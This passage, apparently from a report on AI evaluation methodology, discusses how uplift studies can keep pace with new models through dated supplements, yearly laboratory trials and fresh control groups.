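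*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) proposes an even smaller update. When newer models might change a study's conclusion, it recommends testing them on a subset of the original tasks, chosen from the difficult, borderline and safety-critical items, and publishing the result in a dated supplement, whether it weakens, reverses or supports the original finding. An uplift team could do this between rounds with a few dozen people. CGD also calls for faster trials, and cites an eight-week classroom trial of an AI tutor in Sierra Leone with more than 1,700 students as evidence that a trial can be both fast and large. Those students were already in school, which made them much easier to recruit than novices for a laboratory trial.

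Regular written trials would still not measure how well people perform in the laboratory. The team could add one laboratory trial a year, on a model that had done unusually well in the written rounds, to check whether written scores predict practical success. With about 150 participants, as at Active Site, each laboratory trial would detect only large effects, so the comparison might take several years to become informative.

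The calendar also fits Thorlund and colleagues' advice, because the first round is an ordinary trial and the team can stop or expand after each round. Rounds don't share controls, but a new control group of 96 people needs only about 1,500 paid hours for a two-day task. Those hours are worth using to avoid the assumptions that older controls require.
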